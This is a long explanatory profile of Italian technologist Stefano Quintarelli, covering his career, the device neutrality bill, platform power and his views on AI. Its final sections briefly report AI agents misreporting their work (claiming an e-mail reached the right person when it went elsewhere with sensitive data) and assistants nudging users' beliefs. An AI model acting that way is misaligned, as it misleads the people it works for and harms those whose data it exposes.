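# Stefano Quintarelli on artificial intelligence, digital power and European regulation

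## Who is Stefano Quintarelli, and how did he come to advise governments on AI?

Stefano Quintarelli (born 1965) is an Italian computer scientist, internet entrepreneur and investor who sat in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Italy's parliament, from 2013 to 2018. From 2018 to 2020 he was one of 52 members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which advised the European Commission. He argues that a few large digital firms hold too much power over everyone who has to do business through them, and that the term "artificial intelligence" misleads people about what the software does.

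Quintarelli came to AI policy from telecommunications rather than AI research. Most of his career before 2018 concerned networks. He built one as a student, sold internet access, spoke for the companies that sold it, and then helped write rules for digital markets. Much of the biographical record comes from Quintarelli himself or from organisations he belongs to, so claims that he was "first" at something warrant some caution. Official documents confirm the main dates of his public offices.

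### A student network and an internet provider

In 1989, while studying information science at the University of Milan, Quintarelli founded a student association called MI.NE.R.S. (Milano Network Researchers and Students). According to *Stefano Quintarelli* (2018), a biography from GARR, which runs Italy's research network, the students built the country's first independent e-mail network and its first online system for enrolling in university exams. He had already been working as a software developer and consultant since 1984, mostly for the computer maker Olivetti and the software firm Enidata, according to the *Curriculum Vitae* from his years as a deputy.

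In 1994 he co-founded I.NET, an internet provider. Leftloft's short profile, *Stefano Quintarelli*, names Marco Negri and Franco Groppi as his co-founders. Internet providers charge homes or businesses to connect them to the internet and carry their traffic. A provider that owns no cables has to rent them, often from a larger firm that also sells internet access.

CEPS's *Stefano Quintarelli*, a staff page at the Brussels think tank where he is a senior adviser, calls I.NET the first Italian internet provider business. But in his CV, Quintarelli says only that it was the first commercial provider in Italy aimed at professional customers. The narrower claim is safer, since he had every reason to prefer the broader one.

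By his account, the company grew to about 450 people and €80 million in revenue. It listed on the Milan stock exchange in 2000, the year the dot-com bubble burst, and later passed to British Telecom, which absorbed it into BT Italia in 2007. Quintarelli therefore writes about a bubble in AI with some first-hand experience of the dot-com one.

At I.NET, he also learned early about neutrality. The company housed the first site of the Milan Internet Exchange, where competing networks hand traffic directly to one another. GARR describes the exchange as neutral, meaning that it favours no network over another. I.NET helped to create AIIP, the trade association of Italian internet providers, which Quintarelli chaired until January 2007.

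In 2005 he took up the same principle for the whole internet. Nexa, an internet research centre at the Polytechnic of Turin where he is a trustee, credits him with introducing Italians to net neutrality, at a congress with the American law professor Lawrence Lessig. Net neutrality is the rule that network operators treat all internet traffic alike. Quintarelli was then still working for an internet provider, so the rule he recommended would bind his own industry.

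Quintarelli's other field was security, and he was a founding member of CLUSIT, the Italian association for computer security, and of AIPSI, which represents security professionals. He also lists in his CV design work on shared systems, including a network to link Italy's public offices and a certification authority for banks. A certification authority confirms the identity of parties who deal with each other electronically, which is close to the problem he later worked on with SPID, Italy's public digital identity system.

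### Il Sole 24 Ore and the AGCOM campaign

Quintarelli left I.NET at the end of 2006 and began investing in start-ups. From July 2009 he also advised telecommunications and media companies on strategy and regulation. In April 2011 he became head of digital operations at the group that publishes Il Sole 24 Ore, Italy's leading financial newspaper. The Innovation Group's *Stefano Quintarelli* (2012), a conference biography, gives his title as chief digital officer. He reorganised the group's digital business, chaired its start-up incubator and was vice-chairman of a subsidiary that made software for public offices and firms.

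In that job he worked for a company that sold online, and many such companies reach their customers through platforms. A platform is an online service that connects separate groups, such as buyers and sellers or publishers and readers, and sets the terms on which they deal. In the abstract of his talk "On rights and competition", on Nexa's *Stefano Quintarelli* page, he describes platforms as the mediators of online relationships. He argues that they grew quickly and with little control, largely because a European directive of 2000 exempted them from liability.

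His evidence for the power of intermediaries often comes from business people he has talked to. On a mailing list, Quintarelli (2018) passed on the complaint of an entrepreneur whose intermediary had cut him off for about a week over an administrative mix-up, and who said such firms have "a power of life and death" over companies. This is an anecdote, and he does not name the firm, but it shows that he tends to see a market from the position of the businesses that depend on intermediaries.

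In May 2012 supporters campaigned to make him president of AGCOM, Italy's communications regulator. Internet users and the People of Freedom, the main centre-right party, backed him, and the Italian chapter of the Internet Society compared him to a great figure of the Renaissance. He did not get the post. He left Il Sole 24 Ore in July, and from August he consulted for the Veneto region, where he and other experts drafted proposals for its digital programme. Over the same months he advised a firm in Tashkent on online payments and electronic commerce in Uzbekistan.

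### Parliament

In 2013 Quintarelli won a seat in the Chamber of Deputies as an independent on the list of Scelta Civica, the centrist party of the outgoing prime minister, Mario Monti. The legislature ran from 15 March 2013 to 22 March 2018, according to *Giuseppe Guerini*, the Camera dei deputati's page on another deputy of that term. Quintarelli first sat on the committee for transport, post and telecommunications, and later led his party's members on the committee for European Union policy. He ran Scelta Civica's digital programme and helped start a cross-party group on technological innovation.

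By the middle of 2014, Quintarelli was both a member of parliament and an adviser to the government. He records that he was a consultant to the minister for public administration in Enrico Letta's government, and to the deputy minister for economic development under both Letta and his successor, Matteo Renzi. He sat on an informal steering committee for the education minister. He had also been giving unpaid advice on digital law to members of parliament, ministers and regulators. His best-known bill, on device neutrality, would have given users the right to install and remove any lawful software on their devices. The Chamber passed it, but the Senate never held the final vote.

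### AgID: chairman of a committee, not head of the agency

Quintarelli chaired the steering committee of AgID (Agenzia per l'Italia Digitale), the agency that coordinates information technology across Italy's public offices. He is often wrongly called its president; GARR, for example, calls him "President of AGID". The agency had no such office. Its statute, in the Gazzetta Ufficiale's *Approvazione dello Statuto dell'Agenzia per l'Italia digitale* (2014), provides for a director general, a steering committee and a board of auditors.

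Renzi announced the appointment on 10 July 2014 and, as Blitz Quotidiano reported, named Alessandra Poggiani as the incoming director general in the same statement. Quintarelli counts his term from the following day, but the formal decree, available on AgID's website, dates from 16 October 2014. In it, the minister for public administration, Marianna Madia, set up the committee for three years with Quintarelli as chair. Members received neither pay nor expenses. Quintarelli sat on the committee as the representative of the prime minister's office, and the statute reserves the chair for that representative.

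The two jobs are very different. Under the statute, the director general legally represents the agency, prepares its budget, spends its money and appoints its managers. The committee sets strategic direction. Its main task is to vote on a "strategic model" for public information systems. This plan identifies the databases and infrastructure of national interest, the standards that let different systems work together, and the projects to fund first. The director general attends the committee's meetings without a vote and must carry out its directions on technology and strategy. The chairman decides which other questions go on the agenda.

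So Quintarelli had a real say over the direction of public computing, particularly technical standards, but he did not run the organisation. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri's *DPCM 17 luglio 2020* (2020), a government decree, dates the committee's approval of its strategic model to 4 February 2016. According to AgID, Antonio Samaritani became director general on 30 April 2015, and Teresa Alvaro took over the post on 7 September 2018.

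Assintel (2015), a trade association of Italian technology firms, lists Quintarelli among those who had sent in a CV for the bigger job of director general, and notes that he would have had to give up his seat in parliament if chosen. The statute also bars the director general from private professional work that could conflict with the agency's purposes. It sets no such condition for members of the steering committee, so a sitting deputy with investments in technology start-ups could chair the committee.

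The end of his chairmanship is harder to date. The three-year term in Madia's decree ended in October 2017, but the European Internet Forum's *Speaker profile*, which describes him as a former deputy and a member of the AI HLEG, still lists him as chairman. CEPS now lists the position as one he formerly held.

### The AI HLEG and the years since

The European Commission announced the AI HLEG's members in 2018. Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist at the University of Rome Tor Vergata, sent the news and his congratulations to a Nexa mailing list. He reported that the members were business officials, researchers and other experts. Observers expected the Commission to produce a broad ethical framework for AI by the end of that year.

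Quintarelli's CV from his time as a deputy lists no AI research. The nearest thing is an investment in P.review, a start-up that analysed texts and compiled press reviews. He claims instead to be skilled at analysing questions where markets, technology and regulation meet, and he could point to two decades of practice. This was a relevant qualification for a group advising on how Europe should govern AI. He has also made predictions about what AI systems will be able to do, and his experience is a weaker basis for those.

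He also chaired an advisory group on advanced technologies at UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body that develops standards for trade and electronic business. He sits on the leadership council of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, a UN initiative.

The AI HLEG finished its work before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. ChatGPT and its rivals run on language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next. After further training, they can answer questions, write prose and produce computer code. Much of the AI industry now depends on these models, and Quintarelli's latest book is about that industry's finances.

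Bollati Boringhieri, a Turin publisher on whose scientific committee he sits, brought out all four of his main books:

- *Capitalismo immateriale* ("Intangible capitalism", 2019), on digital intermediaries and the conflicts they create.
- *Intelligenza artificiale* ("Artificial intelligence", 2020), an introduction to what AI is and how it works.
- *Internet fatta a pezzi* ("The internet torn to pieces", 2023), with Vittorio Bertola, on the break-up of the global internet.
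- *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The artificial intelligence bubble", 2026), with Emil Abirascid, on the technology and its market.

The last of these is more measured than its title suggests. Filacchioni (2026) notes in *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale e il futuro del potere tecnologico* that Quintarelli does not treat AI as a passing fashion.

### Business interests

Quintarelli has made his living in the markets he writes about, and still does. He is a general partner of Rialto 1, a venture capital fund that invests in companies that sell to other businesses. A general partner manages a fund's investments and normally takes a share of the profits. Young companies like these may well have to reach customers through a larger firm's service or build their products on top of it, so rules that open up the large platforms could raise the value of such a fund's investments.

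The same point applies to his earlier holdings. In his CV Quintarelli lists stakes in five start-ups, among them Mobile Solutions, which offered business services on mobile devices, Digifashion, which sold Italian fashion online, and Eximia, which made radio-frequency systems for logistics, payments and health care. He gives a start date of January 2007 and no end date, which means he was still an investor while he sat in parliament. He also lists nine items of patent activity, including a method for logging in to wireless networks and a system for certified messages between mobile phones. He belonged to an expert committee that Giesecke & Devrient, a German maker of banknotes and smart cards, had convened to discuss the future of digital identity.

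Quintarelli's consulting between 2009 and 2011 is the interest most likely to draw suspicion. His clients were senior managers at telecommunications and media companies, which have long complained about how much of the money made online goes to the large platforms, and his criticism of platforms suits them. But he has not always taken their side. He supports net neutrality, which restricts what network operators may do with traffic, and GARR blames lobbying by telecommunications operators and device manufacturers for stopping his device neutrality bill in the Senate.

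## Why does he think digital intermediaries hold too much power, and what remedies has he proposed?

An intermediary is a firm that connects users to the people, goods or services they want and sets the terms of access. Quintarelli attributes the power of the largest digital intermediaries to the unusual costs of digital goods. He examines the problem at length in his book *Capitalismo immateriale* (2019).

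### Why digital markets concentrate

Making a physical object takes raw materials, energy, labour and capital, and storing and moving it add further costs. With a digital good, nearly all the cost is in the first copy. Once a band has recorded a song, another copy costs almost nothing to make, store or send. In *A mudança do imaterial*, a review of a Brazilian collection of Quintarelli's essays, Della Giustina (2020) also notes that digital goods do not perish and that one person's use does not reduce what is available to others.

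The low cost of copying helped newcomers at first. In *Disposizioni in materia di fornitura dei servizi della rete internet*, the original device neutrality bill with its explanatory report, Quintarelli, Coppola and colleagues (2014) credited the internet's success to ease of entry, which let a new service compete with the biggest operators on a fairly modest investment.

But low costs per user help the middleman even more. A hotel that wants twice as many guests has to build rooms, while a booking site can list twice as many hotels for very little. Travellers prefer the site with the most hotels, and hotels want to be where the travellers are, so the largest site tends to keep growing. Economists call this a network effect. Users also find it hard to leave a service when they would lose their contacts, reviews or paid-for apps, which is known as lock-in. So the internet cut out the old middlemen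 but brought in new ones. Quintarelli calls the resulting concentration of power "info-plutocracy", according to the media scholar Tiziano Bonini's review, *Il capitalismo immateriale è molto materiale* (2019).

The 2014 report gives the example of a publisher selling a digital newspaper on the iPad. The publisher no longer paid for printing and distribution, but it had to pay 30% to Apple and, under the tax rules of the time, 15% in VAT to Luxembourg. Apple therefore took a good part of the savings.

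Near the end of *Capitalismo immateriale*, Quintarelli makes the same point with the pepper trade. In the seventeenth century, he writes, a pound of pepper bought for £1 in Jakarta sold for £100 in London, and the difference, less transport costs, went to whoever controlled the sea. Even if ships, crews and lost cargoes had cost £30 a pound (an invented figure), the trader would have kept £69. The seller had no other route to London and the buyer had no other source, so neither could bargain the margin down. Bonini sees Apple, Google, Facebook, Amazon, Uber and Airbnb as the modern East India Company.

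Pepper is a material good, though, so the example shows that whoever controls the only route can take the margin, whatever goods travel along it. The economics of copying helps explain how a firm comes to control the route.

### Intermediaries and the intermediated

In June 2018 Quintarelli published an article in the newspaper Il Foglio called "Intermediati digitali, unitevi" (roughly, "Digitally intermediated, unite"), a reference to the closing line of the *Communist Manifesto*. He argued that control of information is now a source of economic power alongside capital and labour, and that the intermediary squeezes both owners and workers, who remain in conflict with each other.

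Juan Carlos De Martin of the Nexa centre praised the article on its mailing list, but he was not convinced by the idea of information on one side and capital and labour together on the other. Quintarelli answered with a hotel. Booking.com, he wrote, takes about 20% of the room price including VAT, which comes to about 24% of the price without it. A hotelier who sells a room for €100 through the site therefore keeps €76, and tries to save on everything from maintenance to staff. Hotels had paid intermediaries before, but those had competed with one another and taken much less. (His 24% assumes Italy's standard VAT rate of 22%. Hotels pay 10%, so the hotelier would keep €78, which hardly changes the argument.)

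His other example was a razor that cost €53 on Amazon and on the website of Unieuro, an electronics chain, but €72 in the Unieuro shop near his home. He bought it from Amazon. He argued that shops in this position cut operating costs and stock first, and then staff.

The hotel is a much better example than Unieuro. Booking.com stands between the hotel and its guests, whereas Unieuro competes with Amazon rather than reaching customers through it. Unieuro loses on price, which hurts the shop but benefits customers. Quintarelli also conceded that some businesses currently gain from intermediaries, which bring them more customers, but he worries that these businesses have become dependent.

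Neither example shows that owners and workers have become allies. The hotelier in his story passes part of the pressure on to his staff. In the same discussion, Vincenzo Giorgino, a social scientist at the University of Turin, said he could not see what was progressive about an alliance with capital, which would replace workers with machines as soon as it could. Quintarelli accepted elsewhere in the exchange that technology holds down wages and removes jobs, and took this as a further reason for political action. That doesn't really answer Giorgino, because an owner and a worker may both want lower commissions and still disagree about who should get the money.

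### How immaterial is it?

Bonini accepts much of the book's analysis but thinks the word "immaterial" is its greatest weakness, because the digital economy depends on undersea cables, server farms, Congolese coltan mines, Asian assembly lines and shipping containers. He considers Apple as much a part of the material world as the oil company Exxon, since it needs raw materials, energy, labour and capital. He also denies that the digital economy broke completely with the past, since newspapers, radio and commercial television already sold something intangible, their audiences' attention. Amazon's workers also work in shifts, and where digital work is less regulated, he blames weak labour conflict rather than the technology.

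These are good objections to the title, but they weaken the economic argument less. That argument depends on the cost of serving one more user, which can be tiny even when the cables and server farms cost billions. A huge fixed cost combined with a tiny additional one favours large firms even more, because a newcomer has to find the billions before it has any users. Bonini's objections are stronger on policy, because people who think of the digital economy as weightless are less likely to ask how much energy it uses or who owns the cables.

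Della Giustina cautions instead that Quintarelli writes as an Italian about technologies available in Europe, and that the regulation he wants may not work the same way in poorer countries.

### "More market"

Quintarelli wants more competition, which he thinks requires more rules. He reworded the slogan "more market" after American friends took it to mean fewer rules. He had meant the opposite, because he thinks "the absence of rules kills the market". In Il Foglio he called for a package of measures on the scale of the response to the industrial revolution, with new forms of taxation, changes to welfare and workers' rights, public safeguards for consumers, and interoperability, which lets users of one service deal with users of a rival.

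Quintarelli would not break up the companies. When *Capitalismo immateriale* appeared, the American senator Elizabeth Warren was proposing to break up Facebook. Bonini describes Quintarelli as looking for a liberal European path between Silicon Valley and Chinese state direction. Bonini thinks interoperability would probably work against digital monopolies, but he doubts that competitive markets are enough for a healthy democracy and wants public and civic platforms as well.

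The 2014 report cites digital television as a precedent for interoperability. Italian law provided for a standard smartcard that fitted every decoder. A viewer who wanted another company's channels could buy and insert that company's card, so the decoder's maker could not decide whose programmes the viewer paid for. Quintarelli wanted to protect the same freedom on phones.

Data portability, the right to take one's data to another service, follows from his view of ownership. In the 2018 discussion he rejected the idea that all data should be public property. His position was closer to "My data are mine", subject to some rules, and he expected encryption to make that control practical. Giacomo Tesio, another participant, replied that computing on encrypted data still took too much computing power to be useful, and proposed spreading computers among people's homes instead. Quintarelli did not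 much care where the computer was, as long as the user controlled it and could switch to another.

### What the device neutrality bill required

The bill, which 23 deputies signed in July 2014, covered networks and devices. Its network provisions barred operators from slowing down particular services or charging different prices for access to them, though a customer could ask to buy priority for a type of traffic. Quintarelli compared the deals he wanted to stop to a motorway company giving lower tolls or higher speed limits to its business partners' hauliers.

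Article 4 applied the idea to devices. According to the report, personal computers had let people install any program from any source, while phones and tablets directed them to a store whose owner set the rules. The article gave users the right to find and use lawful software of their choice on fair and non-discriminatory terms, and to remove software they did not want. Platform operators could not restrict these rights through contracts, technology, pricing or the design of the user experience.

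The first draft let users remove any software. The Chamber's version, which the digital rights group Hermes Center published in English, made exceptions for software that the law required or that was essential to the device, its security, the network or the user's data. These exceptions applied only to removal, which left a gap because the right to install software had no equivalent security clause.

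Under the bill, users would have taken complaints to the AGCM, Italy's competition and consumer authority. Simone Brunozzi, who defended the bill in Boing Boing (2017), explained that the authority would step in if a company blocked an app for a non-technical reason when the device could run it. It would treat the case as a consumer matter and decide it in months. Quintarelli also gave speed as the reason for this design, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Legge anti iPhone, slitta il voto al Senato. Ecco perché*. The European case against Google that ended that summer had taken eight years, and the appeal was only starting. He added that the maximum fine under his bill would be 1/500 of Google's €2.42 billion fine, which comes to a little under €5 million, a small sum for Apple.

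### How it stalled

The Chamber's transport and communications committee began work on the bill in May 2015. *Italy, net neutrality law proposal under consideration* (2016), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, welcomed the original provisions on networks. Two weeks later, its *Loopholes creeping into the Italian proposal on net neutrality* (2016) criticised the amended version for failing to deal with paid priority. The Chamber passed the bill unanimously in July 2016. It used a procedure that lets a committee approve a law without a vote of the full house, according to the Servizio studi del Senato, the Senate's research service.

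The bill had wide support when it reached the Senate. AGCOM (2016), the communications regulator, welcomed the bill's net neutrality principles. Hermes Center lists Google, Microsoft, Booking.com and Italy's main consumer associations as favourable at the Chamber's hearings, and Brunozzi adds Facebook. Apple did not attend or send a written opinion. Booking.com supported the bill even though the 2014 report had attacked hotel booking platforms for stopping hotels from offering better prices elsewhere. But a booking site also has to reach its customers through other companies' phones.

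The main organised opponent was the industry federation behind Confindustria Digitale's *Esame del disegno di legge n. 2484* (2017). One of its members was AIIP, Quintarelli's old trade association. The federation complained that the Chamber had never heard its views and made three objections:

- The EU had adopted its own net neutrality regulation in 2015, and a second set of rules would create uncertainty and discourage investment in networks.
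- The definition of a platform was so broad that products on sale across Europe might break the law only in Italy.
- A right to install anything could let malware onto phones full of personal data.

The government rejected the first objection. In February 2017, the under-secretary Antonello Giacomelli told the Senate committee that the bill was fully consistent with the EU regulation and urged quick approval, according to the Senato della Repubblica's *288ª Seduta* (2017) and the minutes that follow it. A senator then proposed that the committee pass the bill itself, as the Chamber's committee had done, but a week later the chairman reported that the party groups did not all agree. On 10 May the committee backed the Chamber's text without changes. Under the quicker procedure the senator had proposed, that approval could have made the bill law, but instead it needed a vote on the Senate floor.

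The Senate never voted on the bill. On 23 June the Corriere della Sera ran a headline saying it could ban the iPhone in Italy, and MacRumors' *Proposed Law Against Apple's 'Walled Garden' Software Approach* (2017) carried the story to readers abroad. Amendments printed by the Senate that day included four separate proposals to delete Article 4, from senators on both left and right. The Senate postponed the vote. Blitz Quotidiano reported that some members of the Democratic Party, the largest in the governing coalition, objected that the bill restricted freedom of enterprise and targeted Apple.

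Apple's business model was a fair subject for concern, although the headline was wrong. Brunozzi himself wrote that Article 4 covered Apple's ban on rival software sources. AppleInsider's *Proposed Italian consumer protection law unlikely to have any effect* quoted sources inside Apple who expected little or no impact. Antonio Sassano (2017) reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in *DDL*, his slides for a discussion of the bill in Rome that September. He thought Article 4 was right in principle but very hard to enforce, since Apple could always claim that every line of its software was essential. He expected it to create plenty of work for lawyers and admitted that he did not know how to fix the wording.

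Hermes Center blames Apple for the delay. It alleges that an Apple lobbyist came to Rome in the week of 21 June and that within two days the government and a leading figure in the majority had turned against the bill. The government then sent the text to Brussels under a procedure for checking national technical rules. Hermes regarded this as a pretext because the bill protected consumers and set no technical standard. Quintarelli recalled that Apple's chief lobbyist in Brussels had once suggested he withdraw the bill, which is good evidence that Apple opposed it. But the claim that Apple's lobbying stopped the bill rests mainly on timing and on the word of a group campaigning for it, and the party groups had already failed to agree on the fast procedure in February.

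In November 2017 the European consumer organisation BEUC and the Italian association Altroconsumo wrote to the Senate (*Bill n. 2484*, 2017), asking it to schedule the vote and suggesting that the bill could become an example for the EU. The bill lapsed when Parliament's term ended the following March.

### The Digital Markets Act

Four years later the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers. Several of its articles deal with the same problems:

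| | Italian bill, as the Chamber passed it | Digital Markets Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Operators of general-purpose platforms of any size | Only firms that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers |
| Installing software | A right to use lawful software on fair terms, with no security exception | Gatekeepers must allow outside apps and app stores, but may take proportionate security measures that they can justify (Article 6(4)) |
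| Removing software | A right to remove it, except where the law, the device or security requires it | A right to remove apps, except those essential to the system or device that no one else could supply separately (Article 6(3)) |
| Clauses against cheaper offers elsewhere | No specific ban | Banned (Article 5(3)) |
| Enforcement | AGCM, with fines of up to about €5 million | European Commission, with fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover |

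The European law is better designed. It exempts small firms, which addresses much of Confindustria Digitale's complaint about breadth. It lets a gatekeeper protect a device against dangerous software but requires the gatekeeper to justify its restrictions, which partly answers Sassano. Article 6(9) adds free and continuous data portability for users, and Article 7 requires the largest messaging services to work with rivals that ask for it.

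The resemblance does not prove that Quintarelli influenced the law, and BEUC's letter expressed only a hope. The Free Software Foundation Europe's 2021 appeal, *Digital Markets Act*, shows that campaigners were using the term "device neutrality" while the European Parliament debated the text, but it does not connect the drafting of the law to the Italian bill.

### SPID and control of identity

Quintarelli also applies his argument about intermediaries to online logins. In 2018 he predicted that identity would become "the ultimate competitive asset" and said that users should control their own identities.

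Italy's SPID system divides the job of confirming users' identities among several accredited companies. A woman who wants to check her pension contributions on the website of INPS, the social security institute, clicks the SPID button and picks her provider from a list. The site sends her to that provider's page, where she enters her password and confirms the login with a one-time code or on her phone. The provider shows her which details INPS has requested, such as her name and tax code. If she agrees, the provider sends them to INPS in a digitally signed message. INPS checks the signature and lets her in without seeing her password.

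Quintarelli worked on SPID and chaired the steering committee of AgID, the agency that accredits its login providers. His wider theory supports having several providers, because a single company that issued everyone's login would stand between citizens and every service they used. With SPID, any provider's login works on all the public sites, so a dissatisfied user can switch providers. Poste Italiane, the state-controlled postal company, issues well over half of the logins, but its users can leave, which is the protection Quintarelli cares about most.

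The EU has since moved in a similar direction. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer a digital identity wallet and the largest platforms to let users log in with it.

### Can a state stand up to a platform?

Apple's lobbyist had also told Quintarelli that a single state was too weak to impose such rules. Whether a state can do so is the central question of digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or of Europe to set and enforce its own rules for the digital services it depends on. Quintarelli thought the lobbyist's claim unproven and the threat behind it empty. He wrote in 2018 that no company gives up a market worth billions in the short term over a rule whose effects might come much later. Google had closed Google News in Spain, but that service cost it money. South Korea had passed a similar law, which he described as stricter, and people there could still buy iPhones.

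He also rejected the advice to wait for the EU or a world body to act. Competition law, the right to strike and paid holidays had all started in some countries before others, and he expected device neutrality to spread similarly within five to ten years. His forecast was good, as Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in the EU in March 2024, less than six years later, and continued to sell it there. Confindustria Digitale also had a point, because the rule that finally made Apple change came from the EU and covered a far larger market than Italy.

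Quintarelli is less convincing about how much power governments already have. He put their control over payment systems at 99.99% and said that using it against platforms was purely a political decision. European governments can give orders to their own banks, but Visa and Mastercard, both American, handle most card payments in the euro area, so that control depends partly on foreign companies.

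## What does he think AI is, and what does he expect of it?

In November 2019, while he was a member of the AI HLEG, Quintarelli proposed on his blog that people replace the term "artificial intelligence" with SALAMI, which stands for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. He argued in part that some familiar questions about machines sound absurd under the new name, such as "Will SALAMI become conscious?"

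The full name fairly describes the technology. A programmer who wants to block junk e-mail can write the rules herself, such as blocking any message that contains certain words. With machine learning, she gives the program thousands of messages that people have already sorted, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its sorting matches theirs. When the program applies those numbers to a new message, the result is called an inference. This process can be explained without mentioning a mind. Quintarelli's introductory book, *Intelligenza artificiale*, came out a year after the blog post.

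### What a new name can do

Quintarelli sent the post to the Nexa mailing list, where Angelo Raffaele Meo of the Polytechnic of Turin immediately agreed with it. Another subscriber, Giacomo (2019), liked the acronym but thought "learning" was still too human a word. He also objected to "algorithms" because these are real pieces of software, with bugs. He suggested keeping the initials but changing the words to "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

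The term caught on among critics of the AI industry. Enge, in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?*, says the writer Cory Doctorow took it up in March 2023. *Critica di Chatgpt* (Santangelo, Sissa and Borghi, 2025) has a section called "salami" right after its criticism of AI hype, and some members of the Nexa list now use the term as an ordinary noun.

The new name does show that "artificial intelligence" is a loaded term. Someone who hears that "an artificial intelligence" turned down her loan may assume that something weighed up her case, and she may be less inclined to ask who chose the data. But much of the effect comes from naming the technology after a sausage. "Can SALAMI write a computer program?" sounds as silly as the question about consciousness, even though SALAMI can write one. It would also sound odd to ask whether "a mass of cells exchanging chemical signals" could write a symphony,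 though that phrase describes the human brain.

Quintarelli had argued more specifically against comparing programs with brains a few months before the SALAMI post. Giuseppe Attardi, a computer scientist on the Nexa list, had remarked that 1.5 billion parameters is about the number of synapses in a bee's brain. Quintarelli (2019) replied that a single biological neuron is an analogue "computer". He added that the cortex does not simply work the way an artificial network trains, and that nobody has solid hypotheses about how some deeper parts of the brain help form thoughts. These are good reasons not to rank programs and animals by counting connections, but we can't infer from them what a program of a given size can do.

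### Do models only rearrange their data?

Attardi and Quintarelli disagreed again in May 2026, over an open letter that Enrico Nardelli had helped launch. The letter calls generative AI very powerful at reorganising information already in its data, but denies that it builds models of the world as humans do. In the Nexa thread *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), Attardi refused to sign. He argued that nobody has defined understanding "in the human sense", so it means little to say that a machine lacks it, and that what matters is whether the machine can do the tasks people give it. He cited work by AI models on unsolved problems in mathematics and theoretical physics, and a computer science problem that Anthropic's AI model Claude had solved, which surprised the computer scientist Donald Knuth.

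Quintarelli asked how anyone could be sure that pieces of those solutions were not already in the training material. Unless companies disclose that material, he wrote, he could draw no conclusion about a solution's originality or its "inventive step", the patent-law requirement that an invention not be obvious to a skilled person. Quintarelli has patent filings of his own, so he knows how hard it can be to show that an invention is new.

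Attardi replied later in the thread that he meant his examples to illustrate the procedure more than the result. Knuth had described how Claude reformulated the problem, tried things that failed and eventually found a construction that worked. Attardi also pointed to research at Anthropic on translating a model's internal activity into readable text. When the model wrote rhyming verse, the researchers found signs that it had planned the rhyming word well before reaching it.

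Giacomo Tesio set a harder test by asking for reproducible experiments in which a model's output could not have come from rearranging its data. He defined "data" to include the program itself, its starting state and every input, even random ones. No computer program could pass this test, because those things determine its output. By the same standard, a mathematician who derives a theorem from axioms is only rearranging the axioms.

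Quintarelli's objection is more reasonable, and it is strongest when a short solution might already exist in an obscure paper. It is weaker against the procedure Knuth described. Pieces of the solution may well have existed already, as they do for most human solutions, but Claude still had to reformulate the problem, get past its failed attempts and put the pieces together. If "rearranging" includes that work, it isn't much of a limit on what AI can do. Quintarelli is still right that outsiders cannot tell how much of a model's solution comes from earlier authors without seeing its training data, which matters for credit and patents.

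### Plausible answers

In September 2026 Quintarelli presented his book *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* at the Pordenonelegge literary festival. He told the Corriere del Veneto (2026) that AI gives a plausible answer rather than a right one.

A language model builds its answer one likely word at a time. If a lawyer asks for a precedent, the model may name a real case or produce a convincing title, court and date for an invented one. Both answers come from the same process. Quintarelli had made this point in the May discussion, where he wrote that the models produce "artefacts" which we call errors because we give them meaning. He still considered the models very useful. Companies have plenty of work for which an approximation is fine, he wrote, as long as a human stays "in the lead".

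But a plausible answer can also be right, and sometimes a machine can check it. Guido Vetere noted in the same thread that current products do more than predict the next word, because developers add tools and repeated rounds of evaluation to the model. A mathematician can have a model write its proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a step that looks convincing but is wrong will fail. Quintarelli's phrase therefore describes how a model generates text, but not the best that a model and a checker can do together.

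In *DeepSeek Debuts New AI Models to Rival Google and OpenAI* (2025), Quintarelli compares AI benchmarks to multiple-choice quizzes, which he considers a poor guide to ability, often circumvented and sometimes manipulated. This was a fair complaint about many benchmarks, but some of the best evidence takes a different form. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long tasks take skilled people, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it put this "time horizon" at about an hour for the best model of March 2025 and found that the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

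These results are hard to reconcile with a low opinion of what AI can do. But Quintarelli still has a point, because if a model completes tasks of a given length only half the time, somebody has to check which attempts succeeded. That is much harder for a medical opinion or a judgement about a person than for a proof or a program with good tests.

### Delegated decisions and extinction

Quintarelli gave the Corriere an example of this harder kind when he said that some people already want a model to prevent murders. In a hypothetical city of a million people, ten will kill someone in the coming year. A program picks out nine of the ten and wrongly flags only one in a thousand of everyone else. These invented figures are very generous to the program, but it would still list about 1,009 people, only nine of them correctly. Every name might look plausible to a police officer who saw the file,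 and an officer who simply acted on the list would wrong about a thousand people.

He also told the paper that AI acts on us "at a precognitive level" and that we do not notice. Some evidence supports this. Nardelli pointed the Nexa list to an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with AI assistants, which looked for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to act against their own values. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but the rates were higher for personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for these effects, so their approval is a poor safeguard.

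Quintarelli called the idea that AI will exterminate humanity "una sciocchezza" (nonsense), Martini (2026) reported for the news agency Adnkronos in *L'IA sterminerà l'umanità?*. According to the agency's summary, he sees the problem as people who hand over decisions without considering values and responsibility.

He is right to worry about delegation, but this doesn't support his dismissal of extinction risk. People who fear extinction may worry that a very capable system will pursue a goal by means nobody approved, after people have given it enough access to do serious harm. Careless delegation makes that more likely. This fear is about what a machine does, and it doesn't require the machine to become conscious or hate us. Quintarelli doesn't address it with his SALAMI argument, in which he ridicules questions about a machine's inner life.

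Trouble can also arise when people have not been careless. A participant in the May Nexa thread passed on a warning that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, can misreport their work. An agent may report that it e-mailed the right person when the logs show that the message went to someone else, with sensitive data attached.

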